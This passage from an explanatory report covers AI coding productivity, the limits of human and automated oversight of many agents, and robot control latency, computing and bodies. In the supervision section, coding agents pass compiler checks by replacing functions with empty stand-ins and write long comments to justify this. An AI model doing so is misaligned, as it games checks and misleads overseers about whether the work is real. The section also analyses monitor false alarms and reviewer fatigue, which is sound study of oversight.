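The gains shrink further by the time software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimate that successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. For agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741% but releases rose by only 20%.

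To explain this, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. As an illustration, take a single stage where code and human work start with equal weight. If agents supply x times as much code and people do the same amount of work as before, output grows by a factor of

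(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

The number of releases may understate the gain, because each release can contain more than it used to. But in four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months, even though developers were publishing more of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

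### The pace of supervision

A person can't check every action of even one fast agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, includes tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours. Agents averaged more than 150 steps on all of these tasks and between 301 and 450 on 43% of them. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per step, checking 375 steps takes more than three hours, which may be longer than doing the task by hand.

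An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, while this reviewer can check 120. Checking every action of 64 such agents would therefore take 192 reviewers. Checking only the finished work is easier but still slow. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read the million lines of the Bun rewrite.

Sumner instead supervised the process that produced the code. He compared samples of it with the original, followed the agents' output, and changed their instructions when he saw a recurring mistake. At one point, the agents were avoiding compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and they wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

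Automated reviewers made this possible because they worked as fast as the agents they checked. Each saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One found a change that the compiler had accepted but that would have released the same memory twice.

Nineteen known faults still got past the reviewers and the tests, which is few for a program of this size. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer built on the same model as the writer could easily make the same mistake, so adding more copies of that reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes.

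False alarms also limit automated monitoring. Sixty-four agents each taking 360 actions an hour produce about 23,000 actions an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, a person gets 230 alarms an hour, nearly twice as many as the reviewer above can check. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, at most two or three of the alarms each hour will be real. Reviewers may then start approving flagged actions without looking at them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that growing volumes of AI-written code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

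The same study describes a dispute over whether people should review code at all. One side sees human review as the obstacle to faster work, and the company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The other side wants people to stay involved and accountable at every step. Given the figures above, this second approach seems hard to carry out with dozens of agents unless people review only some of the actions. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

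One sensible rule is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. A team can reverse a bad edit before release, but it may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted database. If only one action in 100 needs approval, a reviewer who handles 120 an hour can supervise about 33 agents. The system must recognise risky actions before the agent takes them, and waiting for approval adds delay. An agent that asks for approval at six in the evening may have to wait until nine the next morning, so a nine-minute task would take about 15 hours.

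## Real-time control and on-board computing in robots

A robot that has started to fall has only a fraction of a second to respond, while a software agent can wait overnight for approval. Robots act through a control loop, in which sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a computer chooses a movement, motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats. Because things keep moving while the computer works, each command is based on measurements that are already out of date. If a robot's hand moves at 2 metres a second and the loop has a delay of 100 milliseconds, the hand travels 20 centimetres before it can respond to a change in the camera image.

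### Why delay makes a robot unstable

A late correction can be worse than none. Someone adjusting a shower with slow pipes keeps turning up the heat because the water still feels cold, and a few seconds later gets scalded. In the simplest model of this, a controller reduces an error e in proportion to the error it measured τ seconds ago:

de/dt = −k · e(t − τ)

where k is the strength of the correction. If kτ is below about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and 1.57 the controller overshoots before it settles, and above 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. With twice the delay, a controller can therefore correct only half as strongly before it starts to overshoot.

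Balancing is harder because the error grows by itself. Once a fall is under way, the lean of an upright body grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(L/g) seconds, where L is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This time is 0.32 seconds for a robot whose centre of mass is 1 metre up, so its lean grows by about 37% during a 100-millisecond delay and almost fivefold during half a second. For a pencil whose centre of mass is 10 centimetres up, the time is only 0.1 seconds, which is why people can balance a broom on a fingertip but not a pencil. Small machines and animals need quicker control than large ones for the same reason.

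### Human reaction times

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on, which is slower than many robots. In that time, a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels half a metre.

Reflexes are much faster than voluntary reactions. If something suddenly stretches an arm muscle, the muscle starts to resist after about 30 milliseconds, because the signal goes only to the spinal cord and back. A second response, partly through the brain, follows at 50 to 100 milliseconds and can take account of what the person is trying to do. Nerve length limits the speed of both responses. A signal from the ankle to the lower spine and back covers nearly 2 metres, which takes almost 40 milliseconds at 50 metres a second.

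People compensate for much of the remaining delay by predicting. If you hold a cup and drop a ball into it yourself, your grip tightens before the ball lands. If someone else drops the ball without warning, your grip tightens only afterwards. This shows that people can anticipate the effects of their own movements. Zador and colleagues think the brain relies on prediction more broadly, at every level of sensory processing, and cite cells in the retina that respond most strongly when a scene differs from what is predicted. They acknowledge that the evidence for this as a general theory of the brain is still contested.

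### Slow and fast models in one robot

Most new general-purpose robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Large models interpret instructions and unfamiliar objects better than small ones, but they are too slow to keep a robot balanced. Developers therefore often divide the work between models of different sizes.

*Helix*, which the Californian robot maker Figure released in February 2025, has two parts. System 2, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and writes a list of numbers to shared memory that summarises what the robot should do. System 1, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest list and camera images and issues movements 200 times a second, without waiting for System 2. During training, Figure shifted the two systems' inputs in time to match the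 delay between them on the real robot, so System 1 learned to work with lists that were slightly out of date.

The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a 2026 version that also walks, using a third network called System 0. This network has 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It receives joint positions and body motion but no camera images, much as a spinal reflex works without sight. Figure trained System 0 in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In most robots, motor electronics below this level regulate each motor's current, typically thousands of times a second.

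Memory bandwidth helps to explain these sizes, because a robot has to reload a model's parameters for every update. The table shows how much data each part of Helix would have to read per second with 16-bit parameters, assuming Helix 02 kept the original sizes of Systems 1 and 2.

| Part of Helix | Parameters | Updates per second | Hand's travel between updates at 2 m/s | Gigabytes read per second |
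|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion | 8 | 25 cm | 112 |
| System 1 | 80 million | 200 | 1 cm | 32 |
| System 0 | 10 million | 1,000 | 2 mm | 20 |

The three parts together would need 164 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA lists 273 gigabytes a second for its Jetson T5000, a current computer module for robots, so the module has enough bandwidth for all three. Running the 7-billion-parameter model 200 times a second would take 2,800 gigabytes a second, about ten times what the module can supply.

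A robot whose network issues 200 commands a second updates its commands every 5 milliseconds, but it takes longer than that to react to what it sees. A typical camera takes a new picture only every 33 milliseconds, so several commands may be based on the same image. Each image also has to pass through the network, and the motors then have to move the arm.

A robot with fast control can still work slowly. In Figure's main demonstration, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes using 61 actions, or about four seconds each. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company didn't give error rates or say how many attempts the film took.

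A later version, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes from which Figure had collected no data. It had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). In a controlled comparison, Helix 2.5 completed 56% of tasks in full, while the same network without prior training on human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own results and have not been peer-reviewed, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. A person picks up a toy in a few seconds, so choosing the right movement and recovering from mistakes seem to limit such robots more than control-loop speed does.

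### Action chunking

Other developers let a large model plan many movements at a time. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) explain the method and its problems using π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Each time π0.5 runs, it produces a chunk of 50 actions. The robot carries out one action every 20 milliseconds, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot usually carries out only the first 25 actions before switching to a new chunk.

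Computing a chunk takes longer than carrying out one action. If the model needs δ milliseconds and each action lasts Δt, the delay in whole actions is

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A robot could compute every action just in time only if d were zero. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this as practically unattainable. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, spends 46 milliseconds on reading its inputs before it starts to generate any movement. Even after researchers optimised the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA for speed, it took 321 milliseconds on an A100.

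The simplest solution is for the robot to stop while it waits. If it moves for half a second and then waits 100 milliseconds, it stands still for a sixth of the time. With a 300-millisecond wait, it stands still for three-eighths of the time. The pauses also change how the arm moves, which can make a model trained on smooth demonstrations perform worse.

The robot could instead start computing the next chunk while it finishes the current one. But the two chunks may contain different plans. Suppose the old chunk takes the hand over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching between them makes the arm jerk. Averaging them can be worse, because the averaged path may run into the obstacle.

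### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues solve this with real-time chunking, which makes the new chunk continue from the old one. They compare the method to filling in a missing part of a photograph so that it matches the rest.

Suppose the delay is six actions. After sending a camera image, the robot will carry out the next six actions of the old chunk before the new one arrives, so the method freezes those six. The new chunk should roughly follow the old chunk's remaining 19 actions but may change them if the image shows something new. The final 25 actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model can choose them freely.

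A weight W sets how closely each new action has to follow the old one. It is 1 for the frozen actions and 0 for the last 25. For the ones in between,

W = c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

where i is the action's position in the chunk (counting from 0), H is the chunk's length of 50 and s is the 25 actions carried out between updates. The first action after the frozen ones has a weight of 0.88. Halfway through the overlap the weight has fallen to about 0.19, and at the end it is almost zero. The plan for the distant future can therefore change freely while the next few movements stay nearly the same.

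The model generates a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in five rounds. In each round, real-time chunking estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer, in proportion to W. It must limit these adjustments because, with so few rounds, large ones make the movements unstable. The method copes better with delay and needs no retraining, but calculating the adjustments raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

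Black and colleagues tested it on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding shirts and making a bed. They added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant data centre. They ran each method ten times per task at each delay, for a total of 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

Real-time chunking completed the tasks at the same rate with and without the added delays. The stop-and-wait method slowed down in proportion to the delay, and the averaging methods shook the arms so violently that the robot's safety system shut them off. Even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the stop-and-wait times, real-time chunking finished sooner, which suggests that it also made fewer mistakes. In the match task, which allows no second try, it succeeded more often.

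Ten attempts per task is a small sample, and Physical Intelligence was testing its own method. The advantage over stopping and waiting was statistically significant only with the added delays. Still, the result fits the simulator tests, in which Black and colleagues ran 2,048 attempts per condition on 12 tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. Averaging did badly there even with no delay. The team tested walking robots only in the simulator, and such robots have less room for error than an arm that can hold its position. Other researchers continue to refine the method, for example in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026).

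Smooth movement can hide how slowly such a robot reacts. In these tests, the robot took a new camera image for planning only every half second. If a cup slips just after one image, the robot can't detect the slip until the next one, and then needs another 0.11 to 0.14 seconds to compute a response. The total delay ranges from just over 0.1 seconds to more than 0.6 and averages about 0.37, which is slower than a person pressing a button. More frequent updates would help, and in the simulator they always improved real-time chunking's performance. Helix also uses chunks. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that giving the model a record of the robot's recent positions allowed it to replan more often, so it could correct a grasp in mid-motion when a package shifted.

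### Computing on the robot or in a data centre

Black and colleagues ran π0.5 on a separate workstation in the same building, connected by cable. The workstation used an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card rated at 450 watts. The network connection added 7 milliseconds for the fixed robot and 21 for the mobile one. The mobile robot's small computer took 11 milliseconds to shrink the camera images, compared with 1 millisecond for the desktop computer controlling the fixed robot. The total delay was 109 milliseconds for the fixed robot and 139 for the mobile one, and the model accounted for most of it.

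A distant data centre adds more delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. Routers and wireless links usually add more delay than the distance does, and the total varies from one message to the next. A robot has to plan for the slow messages. Real-time chunking does this by using the longest of the last ten delays as its estimate of the next.

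The connection can also fail completely. With the experiment's settings, the robot would then have 0.4 to 0.9 seconds of planned movement left, depending on how recently a chunk had arrived. When that runs out, an arm can stop and hold its position. A humanoid in mid-step would fall over if it stopped, so it needs at least its balance controller on board.

Google DeepMind offers models that run on the robot and models that run in the cloud. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the generation released in July 2026 included a light version, On-Device 2, that works without a network. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the company's newest model as its most capable. That model runs on cloud servers, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* says this adds latency. Even so, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used it to assemble car parts at several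 Mercedes-Benz plants, with a reported success rate of 96%. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the first Gemini Robotics had a delay of about 250 milliseconds from camera image to movement and used chunks that supplied 50 commands a second.

For slow reasoning, a data centre can give a quicker answer than the robot's own computer. Suppose a robot uses a 100-billion-parameter model to write a 50-token plan. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would fit in the T5000's 128 gigabytes, but reading it takes 0.37 seconds per token, so the plan would take 18 seconds. In a data centre, the MI455X's much faster memory could reduce this to about 0.2 seconds, and even a slow network would add only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

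A robot can also keep working while it waits for a plan. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in the July generation, plans the next step during the current one. Innovation Post reports that the model's estimate of when an action should stop is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough to decide that a bag is full, but a hand moving at 2 metres a second would travel almost 2 metres in that time.

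Where the network is good, it therefore makes sense to do the planning in a data centre and keep balance and quick corrections on the robot. It is harder to decide where to run the middle layer, which guides the hands by sight. A factory can install a server near its robots and get delays close to those Black and colleagues reported, but a robot in a house or on a building site can't rely on delays that short.

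### The computer's share of the battery

The T5000 is the larger of two modules in NVIDIA's current Jetson Thor series.

| | Jetson T5000 | Jetson T4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity | 2.07 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power | 40–130 W | 40–70 W |

Both modules have the same memory bandwidth, so a model that spends most of its time loading parameters would run about equally fast on either, as long as it fits in memory. The larger module is better for work limited by arithmetic, such as processing many camera images. At 130 watts, the T5000 peaks at 16 trillion operations per joule, compared with 10 trillion for the Blackwell server discussed earlier, but the server's figure includes much more equipment around the chips.

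How much the computer shortens a robot's running time depends on what the rest of the robot is doing. The table gives running times in hours for a humanoid with a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, roughly in line with current models. It uses three illustrative levels of power draw for everything except the computer: 100 watts (mostly standing), 330 watts (a mixture of walking and handling) and 800 watts (heavy work).

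| Computer | Standing | Mixed work | Heavy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 at 130 W | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| T4000 at 70 W | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Either module at 40 W | 16.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| A brain's 20 W | 19.2 | 6.6 | 2.8 |

At 130 watts, the computer uses 57% of the robot's power while it stands, 28% in mixed work and 14% in heavy work. Replacing it with one that needed only 20 watts would add about an hour and a half to a five-hour shift, though choosing a lower power setting would provide much of that gain. For a robot that spends most of its day standing and watching, the 20-watt computer would nearly double the running time.

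The brain's efficiency would matter more for how much computing power the robot could carry. A B200 accelerator rated at 1,200 watts would drain the same battery in an hour and a half of mixed work, even without the rest of the server or its cooling equipment. If engineers could run a data centre model on 20 watts, a humanoid could do all of its planning on board without depending on a network. The computer would also add much less heat to a body already warmed by its motors, since nearly all the power a computer uses becomes heat.

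### Insects and flying robots

Flying robots have much less power and weight to spare. A 30-gram drone might hover on 8 watts, a fifth of the T5000 module's lowest power setting, and the module is about as big as the drone.

A honeybee, by contrast, finds flowers several kilometres away and returns to its hive using a brain that has about a million neurons and weighs around a milligram. If bee brain tissue used energy at the same rate per gram as human brain tissue, the brain would run on about 14 millionths of a watt. Insect tissue may use several times more, but even 100 millionths of a watt is only about 0.2% of the roughly 50 thousandths of a watt that the bee needs to fly.

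Bees manage this partly by avoiding difficult calculations. When an animal flies past a surface, the image of that surface moves across its eye at an angular speed of

ω = v/D

where v is the flying speed and D is the distance to the surface. A landing bee keeps ω roughly constant. If it holds ω at 3 radians a second, it flies at 3 metres a second when it is 1 metre from the surface and at 30 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres away. It slows down smoothly without ever measuring its speed or its distance. In a narrow tunnel, bees stay near the middle by keeping the image speed equal on both sides. Zador and colleagues make a related point about flies, whose visual systems suit the patterns of image motion that their own way of flying produces.

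Engineers have copied the principle. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues fitted a drone weighing about a kilogram with an event camera and Intel's Loihi chip, the predecessor of Loihi 2. A spiking network of 28,800 neurons estimated the drone's motion from the camera's view of the floor and updated its control commands 200 times a second. The drone could hover, land and fly sideways.

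Running the network took only 7 to 12 thousandths of a watt, but the chip drew almost a full watt even when idle. This idle power was about 99% of the total and at least 10,000 times the estimated power of a bee's entire brain. The drone also did much less than a bee, since it could not recognise places or find its way home.

Ordinary chips can fly a drone well enough to beat human champions. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three champions, who flew using video from cameras on their own drones. Swift won 15 of 25 races. It weighed 870 grams and carried an Intel tracking camera, motion sensors and a Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer that draws up to about 15 watts. A drone of that size probably needs more than 100 watts to hover, so the computer used a modest share of its power.

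Swift took about 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, compared with about 220 for the pilots. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 5 metres in the extra 180 or so milliseconds. Swift also had data from motion sensors, while the pilots couldn't feel the drone's motion. The pilots had better video, at 120 frames a second compared with Swift's 30. The network that steered Swift had only about 20,000 parameters, a five-hundredth as many as Figure's balance network. It could be this small because other software had already worked out the drone's position.

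In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former drone-racing world champions in Abu Dhabi. It carried a single forward-facing camera, motion sensors and a Jetson Orin NX computer, which typically draws 10 to 25 watts. A neural network sent commands directly to the motors, without a conventional controller in between.

These races suited machines unusually well because the course was known in advance, the gates were easy to recognise, and a few hundredths of a second could decide the result. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift's controller in simulation for one particular track, so a new track required new training. By comparison, a bee can learn the way to a new patch of flowers in a few flights.

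## Robot bodies and animal bodies compared

A bee flies better than any drone of its size, but besides a more efficient brain, it has muscles, wings and senses that drones lack. Better computers would bring robots closer to animals only where computing is the limiting factor.

In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compared animals and robots at running, by which they mean any movement on legs. They concluded that animals were ahead in range, agility and robustness. For example, a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, while a robot's range and agility drop sharply under a heavy load. To look for the cause, the researchers divided runners into five subsystems (power, frame, actuation, sensing and control) and compared each one in animals and robots.

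### Comparing the parts

The table gives some of the measurements from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024). Actuators are the parts that produce movement, and torque is turning force.

| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy, kWh per kg | 6.7 (fat) | 0.2 (battery) |
| Power | Power delivered, kW per kg | 1.2 | 10.9 (battery) |
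| Frame | Strength for its density, kPa·m³ per kg | under 90 (bone) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Peak torque, Nm per kg | 6–133 (muscle) | 14–164 (electric motor) |
| Actuation | Power, W per kg | 50–350 (muscle) | 1,000–10,000 (electric motor) |
| Sensing | Light sensors | up to 100 million | 100 million |
| Control | Signal delay, as a share of the leg's natural swing | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
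| Control | Neurons | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

Robots match or beat animals in most rows, but animals clearly lead in stored energy and number of neurons, and have far more touch sensors.

The row for neurons compares brains with spiking chips, although most robots use ordinary processors. Burden (2024) explains in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the work, that nobody has a rigorous way to compare a transistor with a neuron. He doubts that the number of neurons matters much, because one parasitic wasp can still fly and find hosts after destroying more than 7,000 of its 7,400 neurons as it develops. A wasp's needs may differ from those of a heavy runner that can break a leg, but Figure's balance network, with only 10 million parameters, also suggests that legged movement needs little computing power.

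### Muscles and motors

The table's figures for motors come from different devices, so no single motor achieves both the highest torque and the highest power. A motor that drives a leg directly can deliver thousands of watts per kilogram, but the one Burden lists produces only 14 newton-metres of torque per kilogram. Gears and other transmissions increase the torque but add weight. An artificial ankle from MIT reaches 164 newton-metres per kilogram and delivers 329 watts per kilogram, while another joint with a spring delivers only 94 watts per kilogram.

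Human elbow muscles produce up to 133 newton-metres per kilogram, and knee muscles can sustain about 117 watts per kilogram for several minutes. A complete robot joint is therefore roughly comparable to muscle, and the large advantage in the table is for bare motors. Motors also turn more than 90% of the energy they receive into movement, compared with about 30% for muscle, and they can drive a joint in both directions, whereas a muscle can only pull.

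### Fat and batteries

A kilogram of fat holds 39.5 megajoules. Fat tissue is 87% fat, and cells convert about 70% of its energy into ATP, which powers muscles, so a kilogram of fat tissue supplies 24 megajoules, or 6.7 kilowatt-hours. A kilogram of robot battery holds about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. Burden and colleagues describe this as a 50-fold advantage for fat, but the numbers in their supplement give a 31- to 35-fold advantage.

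Fat's advantage over batteries shrinks again when the energy is converted into movement. Muscles working at 30% efficiency get about 2 kilowatt-hours of work from a kilogram of fat tissue. Motors working at 90% efficiency get 0.18 kilowatt-hours from a kilogram of battery, so fat provides about 11 times as much work per kilogram. That difference is still large for a robot crossing a desert, but Burden points out that it hardly matters in a building with sockets.

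Batteries can release their energy much faster than animals can. One of the robot batteries in the supplement can fully discharge in 72 seconds, so robots are well suited to short sprints.

### Cost of transport

The cost of transport shows how much energy a body needs to move. It is the energy used divided by the body's weight times the distance:

c = E / (m·g·d) = P / (m·g·v)

where E is energy, m is mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), d is distance, P is power and v is speed. The result has no units, so it allows comparisons between bodies of very different sizes.

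A 70-kilogram person walking at 5 kilometres an hour uses roughly 840 millilitres of oxygen a minute. At 21 joules per millilitre, that is 294 watts. The person weighs 687 newtons and moves at 1.39 metres a second, so the cost of transport is 294 / (687 × 1.39), or 0.31. Excluding the 88 watts a resting body uses lowers it to 0.22.

A humanoid's cost of transport is harder to work out, because makers seldom publish its power use at a known speed. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, a 2023 review, found no data on running endurance or power consumption for most robots. The humanoid in the earlier battery example draws 460 watts in mixed work, including 130 for its computer. If it weighs 70 kilograms and walks at 1.2 metres a second on that power, its cost of transport is 0.56, or 1.8 times the person's. A 20-watt computer would lower this to 0.42, so computing would explain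 about half of the gap. The rest would come from the body, even though its motors are three times as efficient as muscle.

Robot rats also use more power than real ones. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* reports that a rat running hard uses about 7 watts, while robot rats average 13.4 watts and move more slowly.

Range depends on both the cost of transport and the energy store. The walker uses about 212 kilojoules per kilometre, so a kilogram of fat tissue is enough for roughly 160 kilometres. The humanoid uses 383 kilojoules per kilometre, so a kilogram of battery is enough for less than 2 kilometres.

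Engineers can build a much more efficient walker if they give up other abilities. Ranger, a 9.9-kilogram robot, walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one charge. Burden and colleagues put its cost of transport at half that of a walking person. Its batteries weighed about 2.3 kilograms, and robot batteries hold 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which gives a cost of transport between 0.13 and 0.39 if Ranger used all of its charge. Their estimate is therefore possible, though Ranger's cost of transport may have been closer to a person's. Ranger walked on a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it.

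### Putting the parts together

Few robot parts are worse than an animal's, so Burden and colleagues conclude that animals outperform robots mainly because their parts work together better. They imagine a cyborg made from the best parts of animals and robots, with body fat for energy, carbon-fibre bones, muscles and fast electronic wiring. They suspect that engineers couldn't make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation with unbreakable limbs, perfect sensing and almost unlimited computing power.

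This is a judgement by experienced roboticists, who didn't run the simulation. If they are right, more processing power alone wouldn't help much, but better software might, because someone would still have to work out which commands to send to that ideal body. Their "integration" therefore includes part of what others would call the computing problem.

They give four reasons why integration is hard. Engineers have no agreed measures of agility or robustness to aim for. Improving one part can make another worse, and parts can behave unexpectedly once joined. There are also far too many designs to try, since a robot with 20 features and ten options for each could take 10^20 forms.

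HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to stand on a penny, shows how improving one ability can limit another. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* (2024) reports that it runs forwards and backwards very fast for its size but is worse at moving sideways or over bumps. A cockroach, by contrast, can cross gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks. Kaushik Jayaram, who helped design the robot and co-wrote the study comparing robots with animals, hopes to reduce such trade-offs by building legs that each contain their own motor, sensors and circuits.

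### Races against people

In 2024, Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were faster than robots at every size, but by 2026 humanoids were beating the fastest people.

| Event | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

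Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won both sprints at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026; *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026). The 2025 times come from The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) for the 100 metres and Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) for the 400. Global Times gives the best 100 metres of 2025 as just over 12 seconds, which would make the improvement much smaller, but the other two events also improved, by factors of 2.3 and 3.2.

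A robot from the phone maker Honor won the Beijing half marathon in April 2026 (Bell, 2026, *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing*). In the 2025 race, only six of the 21 robots finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*).

Motors and batteries don't become two or three times as good in a year, so much of the gain probably came from using them better, as Burden and colleagues would expect. But the bodies changed too. Honor lengthened its sprinter's legs by 10 centimetres before the games. Heat limits how long a motor can work at high power, and Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) describes a liquid-cooling system that kept the winning robot's joint motors from overheating.

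Hardware may also set the limit once a robot is well controlled. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that the top speed of most four-legged robots rises roughly in line with motor power relative to weight. It looks for ways to use the body's natural dynamics to reduce the torque the motors need, which is a form of integration.

The races show only that robots can run fast on a prepared course. After its first record in August, Tiangong Ultra hit the stopping mat and stumbled into the crowd, and Honor's robot was carried off on a stretcher. ABC News' *A chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that the winner of a later heat fell at the padded barrier with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, told the Associated Press that the harder questions are whether robots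 can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

Specialisation also helped the half-marathon winner, which has simple blades instead of hands. Honor's assistant robot has five-fingered hands, but Live Science gives its top speed as 4 kilometres an hour, less than a sixth of the winner's average. People are also slow runners for their size. Honor's sprinter reached 14.5 metres a second in a test, while a greyhound, which weighs about half as much as a person, can run at around 17.

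The half marathon also gives a rough idea of how much a human operator adds. About 60% of the robots ran by remote control, and the fastest of them finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, only 4% faster than the autonomous winner. (The organisers added 20% to the remote-controlled robot's time, which made it slower than the human record.) The operator probably only steered while the robot's own computer kept it balanced, so the comparison shows how much a human helps with navigation, not with running.

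### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless although they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because people aren't very good at it, so machines have less to match.

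Language models fit the first half of the paradox, since they can write programs and answer exam questions while robots still struggle to handle towels. The results from robots fit the second half less well. Robots reached champion level at sprinting before they could fold laundry well, and Popa reports that roboticists regard speed on a known course as far easier than laundry. The evolutionary explanation suggests that running should be harder, because animals were running long before any of them had hands like ours.

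The predictability of a task seems to be a better guide to how well robots do it. A sprinter repeats one movement on a flat track and touches only the ground. Animals evolved to move through mud, rubble and snow, where robots still do much worse, so Moravec's explanation may hold for running in the wild.

The success rates given earlier for robots that handle objects follow the same pattern. Apptronik's humanoids succeeded 96% of the time in car plants, where the same parts arrive repeatedly, while Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded 56% of the time in unfamiliar homes. The companies reported both rates, and the tasks differ too much for the gap to measure the effect of the setting alone. ABC News quotes China's People's Daily as saying that housekeeping and caregiving robots are still in a pilot phase.

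Household jobs also take many steps, so small error rates add up. If a robot performed each of the 61 actions in Helix 02's dishwasher demonstration correctly 96% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish the job in only 8% of attempts. To finish half the time, it would need a success rate of 98.9% per action. A robot that can recover, for example by noticing a dropped plate and picking it up, could have a much lower success rate per action, so Hong's question about recovery matters even more in a kitchen than on a track.

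### Data

Many roboticists think robots are limited more by a lack of experience than by a lack of computing power. Figure's controlled comparison supports this. Prior training on human behaviour raised Helix 2.5's success rate from 9% to 56% without changing the network's size or the computing it needed on the robot.

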